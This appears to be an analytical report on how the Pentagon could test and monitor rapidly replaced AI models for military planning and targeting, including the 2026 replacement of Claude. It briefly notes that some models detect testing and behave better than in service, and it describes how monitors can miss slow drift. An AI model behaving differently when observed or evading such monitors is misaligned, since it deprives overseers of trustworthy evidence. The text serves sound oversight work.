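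On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is plausible for future reports, since software can combine scattered details much faster than an analyst can, but it is weaker for reports that anyone could have downloaded for years. POGO points out that the law also requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version and the Pentagon to post such reports publicly. On 17 August the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO had published a list of those addresses.

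## Testing systems whose models are replaced within weeks

Even a fully staffed test office would struggle to test new AI models on the Pentagon's timetable. The Department of War wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that it could not rely on models that are "months or years old". It wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and intends to make this a primary criterion for buying them. New AI systems must also have open interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

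The strategy lists testing and certification, along with data sharing, contracting and security approvals, as areas where "blockers" slow the department down. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law. In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Removing a barrier to testing could help the testers, for example by giving them a dataset they lacked. But the strategy is aimed at policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which could include the tests themselves.

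The department plans to track its AI projects by speed of deployment, length of operational cycles, usage and effect on missions, and to base much of its future funding on usage and effect. The list does not include error rates, although a good measure of effect on missions would have to account for them.

### How many trials fit into a month

The crisis simulations published in 2026 involved four versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (4, 4.5, 4.6 and 5.5). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in September that the leading model changes every month and maybe every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The number of major releases depends on what counts as major, but on the modest assumption that four suppliers each release one major model every three months, the department would have 16 to test in a year.

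The calculation that gave 59 trials in the airstrike study works for any failure rate p. To be 95 percent confident that a system's true failure rate is below p, testers need it to pass so many independent trials that a system with failure rate p would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. For n trials, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes that one team of experts can score 20 trials a day.

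| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure | Working days for one model | Working days for 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 | 48 |
| 1% | 299 | 15 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 | 2,400 |

One team could rule out a 1 percent failure rate for all 16 models if it did nothing else all year. Ruling out a 0.1 percent rate would take about ten teams, and each model would need 150 team-days of scoring within its 30 days. These figures cover a single task, such as drafting supply orders. A model that also ranks targets and writes intelligence summaries needs a separate set of trials for each task.

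Even under the stricter standard, a busy headquarters would have many failures. The Iran campaign averaged 342 targets a day. At that pace, a failure rate of 1 percent would produce more than three failures a day, and 0.1 percent would produce about one every three days.

The test can also reject models that meet the requirement. A model that fails 0.5 percent of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials to reach the same confidence.

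All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent, which is difficult to arrange because writing a new scenario takes experts much longer than rerunning an old one. A team might write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, 300 clean runs provide little more evidence than 30, and 30 clean trials can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent. This is a realistic worry, because in the airstrike study by Bagci and colleagues, one of the trained programs committed all 34 of its violations in the same scenario.

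Testers could save time by having another AI model score the results, but research summarised by Richard and colleagues shows weaknesses in these automated judges. In the first expert-scored test of such judges, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the scoring instructions can change their verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Editing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same can raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Automated judges are therefore better suited to flagging cases for human review than to deciding whether a system passes.

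### When a task has many steps

An agent that plans a supply convoy may need 20 steps, including finding the stock figures, choosing a route, checking the bridges and drafting the order. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the agent gets all 20 right about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). For the whole task to be right 99 percent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.95 percent of the time. Showing that a single step is this reliable takes about 5,990 trials without an error.

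Real steps are not independent, because each one works with what the previous steps produced. Invented figures show how much this matters:

| What happens during the 20 steps | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| Each step is right 99% of the time, and nothing corrects an error | 82% |
| The same, but the agent notices and repairs half of its errors | 90% |
| Steps are right 99% of the time at first, but 97% in the second half because the agent has more material to keep track of | 67% |

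Errors can also cluster. An agent doing 20-step tasks might misread the order in one task out of 20, get every step of that task wrong, and make no mistakes in the other 19. It would get 95 percent of its steps right and succeed at 95 percent of its tasks. Someone who knew only the step figure and assumed that errors were independent would predict that 36 percent of tasks succeed.

Testing whole tasks avoids this problem, since 299 clean tasks rule out a 1 percent failure rate however many steps each task has. But an expert needs much longer to score a 20-step plan than a single answer, so scoring 20 plans a day may be optimistic. The expert also has to check the steps, not just the final plan. An agent might ignore a report that a bridge was down and still recommend the right road, because someone had repaired the bridge that morning. That plan would pass a test that scored only the final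 plan, but the same mistake could strand the next convoy.

### Why a good test result may not carry over

Richard and colleagues examined what testers assume when they apply a result from the test range to the system in the field. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly by American, British and NATO organisations, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. For each practice, they asked what has to be true of a system for the test to be informative. They then compared the resulting eight assumptions with seven properties of agentic systems: lasting memory, shifting priorities, a growing set of tools, an open-ended range of actions, the freedom to choose sources, variation that builds up from step to step, and delegation to other agents. These properties weaken all eight assumptions.

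| Group | What a conventional test assumes | What an agentic system may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Combine its tools in ways that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Choose its own sources during the task |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay the same | Gain tools and subordinate agents after approval |
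| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Follow a different path each time |
| Stability | Results remain valid until someone declares a change | Behave differently as its memory fills |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | Reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Pass on text that another agent misunderstands |
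| Supervisability | A person understands the system and can stop it in time | Do more, or do it faster, than one person can follow |

Sorting behaviour into classes makes ordinary software testing practical. A tester who has tried a payment of £50 doesn't need to try £51. But an agent that manages forces might propose moving a repair unit between two rear areas, and then propose moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack starts. If a tester classes both as "reassigning a unit" and tries only the first, the test won't show how the agent handles the second, more dangerous case.

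Richard and colleagues find that the weakness in an assurance case for a system whose model is replaced within weeks lies in the argument linking the evidence to the claims. A contractor can complete every required test honestly and still have little reason to expect the system to behave the same way in a headquarters six weeks later. More trials of the same kind would make the result more precise, but no more relevant to how the system will behave by then.

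### One planning system, from test to headquarters

Several assumptions can fail together, as in a planning scenario where a main agent merges the work of three subordinate agents for supply, strikes and intelligence collection. The system in this scenario also remembers its earlier drafts, which influence later ones.

Two staffs can give the system the same objective and information and receive different plans, even if neither has made a mistake. Small differences early in a run can lead the agents along different paths, which may also take different amounts of time. Testers therefore have to run the system many times and measure how far the plans differ, how many are acceptable and how long the slowest takes, because there is no single correct plan to check the output against.

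Next, the tester examines the three subordinate agents separately, and all three pass. For example, the supply agent might assume that ships will start unloading at a port on the tenth day, while the strike agent assumes that aircraft will finish destroying the coastal missiles on the twelfth. Each plan is sound by itself, but together they put ships within range of working missiles for two days. In a human staff, the supply and strike officers would probably notice this when they compared plans. The main agent now does that coordination, so the headquarters has lost a check it may never have written down.

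Testing the whole assembly, the obvious approach, may produce measurements that are too noisy to be useful. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. A team comparing two such methods with a few runs each could easily pick the worse one.

The system then enters service, and after three weeks its memory contains rejected plans, old intelligence and its own conclusions about what the commander prefers. This history influences every new plan, although no tester has seen it. The version number has not changed since approval, so the usual procedures do not require a new test. Wiping the memory each night would restore the tested condition, but the staff wants the system partly for its memory.

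Testers could address some of these problems by starting trials from several saved memories instead of an empty one, and by running a simple program that compares the dates and positions in the subordinate plans. That program would catch the conflict at the port, but not a case where two agents used the same dates and interpreted the commander's phrase "secure the port" differently.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solutions, and that formal documents tend to leave out what experienced testers do in practice. They also acknowledge that they ran no experiments, mostly inferred the effects from descriptions of agents and test methods, and identified human supervision as a gap without assessing ways to close it. Their work is good evidence that the published methods leave questions open, but it cannot show how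 often an agent passes a test and then fails in a headquarters. For a narrow task with little use of memory, the difference between an agent's performance in tests and in service might be small. Running the same trials with old and new memories would show whether it is.

### Narrower approvals and fixed limits

The easiest way to make testing manageable is to approve software for a narrower range of tasks. A broad claim such as "this agent plans operations reliably" would need trials of every kind of operation. A test team could examine a narrower claim within weeks, for example that the agent can draft plans for delivering ammunition by road for one corps, using a fixed list of data sources. Developers of self-driving cars similarly define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Richard and colleagues warn that military conditions are harder to define in advance, partly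 because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the definition. Staffs also tend to find new uses for software they like, as happened when Maven spread from targeting to budgeting, so the software should block tasks it isn't approved for.

A separate program can enforce some limits by checking each action before the agent carries it out. It could block any message sent to a weapon without an officer's approval, or any flight plan through closed airspace. One reinforcement-learning program flew through closed airspace in a third of its test missions, and such a filter would have been enough to prevent this. These checks are especially useful when models change often, because the checking program stays the same and its tests remain valid as long as the new model cannot bypass it.

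A program that enforces fixed limits can apply only rules that someone can state precisely, and only with the data it has. It can compare a target's coordinates with a no-strike list, but it cannot decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If the list leaves out a school, the program will allow a strike on it. Fixed limits are most valuable against severe errors that are easy to describe but so rare that a few hundred trials may not reveal them.

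### Comparing the new model with the old

For each new model, a test team can reuse a library of cases with known good and bad answers. It can run the old and new models on all of them and concentrate on the cases where the results differ. This method, called a paired regression test, is the remedy that best fits a 30-day schedule.

In a hypothetical library of 1,000 cases, the old model gets 20 wrong. The new one corrects 15 of these but makes 10 new mistakes, so it gets 15 wrong. Experts have to study only the 25 cases that one model got right and the other got wrong, because they already know the answers to the rest. At 20 cases a day, this takes little more than a day.

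The drop from 20 errors to 15 is weak evidence that the new model is better. It corrected 15 of the old model's errors and made 10 new ones, and if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 42 percent of the time. The ten new errors deserve more attention than the total, because officers have learned to watch for the old model's errors but have never seen these. A briefing on the ten examples could reach every headquarters before the new model is installed there.

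The saving is largest when software can compare the answers, such as which battery should fire at which missile. Two written campaign plans will always differ in wording, so experts have to judge whether the difference matters. Each case also needs several runs, because a model may fail only one time in five. The library has to stay secret, because suppliers can train on any cases they see. It also needs new cases, because last year's decoys are a poor test of how a model will handle this year's. Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave better than they would in service, so results on artificial cases may be too favourable.

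### Staged use, monitoring and approvals that expire

After these tests, the department could introduce the model in stages. It might first run on live data without influencing decisions, while analysts compare its output with the old model's. One headquarters would then use it, and the others would follow if no serious fault appeared.

A rare fault can still get through. At 300 recommendations a day, a headquarters receives 3,000 in ten days. A fault that affects one recommendation in 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of occurring at least once in that time. If reviewers notice only a quarter of such faults when they occur, the chance that anyone finds it falls to 53 percent. Ten days without a reported fault at one headquarters are therefore modest evidence that the system has no such fault, and even weaker evidence for a theatre with different terrain, allies and data.

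Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, because an agentic system can change without an update. Richard and colleagues describe software that records an agent's choice of tools and sources, learns the normal range of variation, and raises an alarm when behaviour moves outside it. If the monitor keeps updating that range, it can miss a slow decline, since each week looks much like the last. To catch such a decline, the department could preserve a copy of the system exactly as approved, including its memory at the time, and regularly run it on a sample of the tasks given to the system in service. A growing difference between the two would show that the fielded system had changed, although an expert would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement or a fault.

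Recording the source of each item in an agent's memory would make that decision easier. An officer who takes over the night watch may inherit a map on which the agent has mixed sensor reports with its own inferences. If the agent labels each entry as one or the other, the officer can discard an inference when new evidence contradicts it. The correction also has to reach every subordinate agent that used the inference, which current systems often handle poorly.

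Approvals could have an expiry date and a list of events that end them early, such as a new model, a new data source, a new subordinate agent or an alarm from the monitor. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have comparable arrangements. American medical regulators, for example, can approve a device together with a plan for specified future changes, so the maker doesn't need a new approval for each one. A headquarters might do the same for minor model updates that pass the paired test, and require a longer examination when an update gives the agent a new kind of task.

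The consequence of an expired approval must also be one a commander can accept. If the software stops in the middle of a campaign, someone will extend the approval without looking at the evidence. A better rule would return the headquarters to the previous approved model, or require a second officer's review until the tests are complete. This requires keeping the old model available and naming a person who must renew or withdraw the approval. The testing itself has also been harder to arrange since the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office.

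Most of these proposals remain untested in command and control, as Richard and colleagues acknowledge. Fixed limits and paired comparisons are the best candidates for early adoption, because a test team can check within days whether they work. Monitoring for changes in an agent's goals is much less mature, because researchers have not agreed how to distinguish a sensible change of priorities from a misunderstanding of the commander's intent.

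### The forced replacement of Claude

In 2026 a dispute over contract terms, rather than a technical failure, forced the Pentagon to replace a model that its staffs already relied on. The January strategy called for models without restrictions on lawful military use and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude had been the first model of its kind on the department's classified networks, wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies were behind in specialised government applications.

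President Trump then directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months for the Department of War and other agencies using Claude to phase it out, according to Executive Gov. Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) dates the designation to February, while *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced on 5 March that it had formally notified the company. The war with Iran had just begun, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that one priority was to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat operations, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

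The Marine Corps soon ruled out using Claude in Maven, as a colonel confirmed on 20 March in Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

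In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. A Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), says the department had planned to stop by the end of August but was about two months late because Claude was part of so many systems. The BBC report came only five weeks after that deadline, so the delay was probably shorter than two months.

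Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October a bipartisan group of former officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

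#### What is known about the retesting

Installing another model was much quicker than the work surrounding it. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, says the exchange takes minutes and quotes a source close to Palantir who called it "simple". *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven's software because it contained prompts and automated procedures that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Meanwhile, some staff searched large datasets by hand in Excel, and others delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle.

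In the same article, one contractor expected certifying the replacements to take months. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, said it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. By Michael's account, Maven switched models in well under half that time. The estimates may have been too high, perhaps because Palantir's platform already had approval and only the model inside it was new. The department may also have shortened the checks, but nobody has published enough about the retesting to tell.

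The public evidence about quality consists mainly of opinions. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster". In March an IT contractor had called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may be right about the versions they meant, since the models changed between March and September. But Michael had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and had reason to present the change as a success, while the contractor's colleagues had just lost a tool they liked. In late October Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. Users' preference for the new model is also weak evidence of its accuracy, because a fast and well-written answer can name the wrong building.

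The paired test described above would have provided better evidence. The department had both the old and new models running on classified systems for months, and could have compared their answers to the same questions. It may have done so, but no results are public. Such results would have helped the people who had to change their habits. Lauren Kahn, who co-designed the aircraft-identification experiments, told Scientific American that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected the change to be hardest for the most experienced users, who had built the most elaborate procedures around the old model.

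The complete change of supplier in this case took about seven months, compared with the 30 days that the strategy allows for a new model. A normal update would probably take less time, because a new version from the same supplier usually needs less rebuilding than a competitor's model, and in this case the lawsuits gave people a reason to wait. Michael reasonably concluded that the Pentagon should not have depended on a single model. Keeping several ready makes it easier to replace one but multiplies the testing, because officers in different headquarters may be using models that fail in different ways.

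### The case for fielding first

The best argument for the 30-day rule is that delay also harms people. If a new model recognises ambulances more reliably than the old one, every week of testing leaves the worse model in use. Michael made a military version of this argument when he asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model had fallen behind its competitors. Using a model in the field also provides information that no test range can, including how tired officers phrase their questions and which decoys the enemy has started to build. A test that takes 150 working days may produce precise results for a model that is no longer in use.

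Whether to wait for a test depends on how often new models are worse than the ones they replace. A headquarters might receive 300 recommendations a day from an old model that is wrong 0.2 percent of the time. A test lasting 15 working days takes 21 calendar days, during which the old model would make 12.6 errors on average. Over the same period, a new model that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time would make 6.3, but one that is wrong 2 percent of the time, perhaps because it misreads a local map format, would make 126.

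| Policy during the 21 days | Expected errors if 1 new model in 20 is bad | Expected errors if 1 in 10 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model while testing | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Field the new model at once | 12.3 | 18.3 |
| Field it at once, and return to the old model after 3 days if it is bad | 7.4 | 8.6 |

The first two policies perform almost equally well when one new model in 20 is bad, but waiting is clearly better when one in ten is bad. The department could estimate the share of bad models from past updates if it kept records of how each one performed. The third policy beats both, which supports those who want to move fast, but it works only if the headquarters recognises a bad model within three days and still has the old one ready.

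For some tasks, a staff could reasonably update a model within days, after a short paired test. If a model drafts supply orders with the wrong units of measurement, depot staff will report the error the same morning. Errors in choosing targets are different, because a strike on the wrong building can look like a success on the map for months. Data from use is then worth little unless someone finds out what each building was, and the only chance to discover the error in time is before the model enters service.
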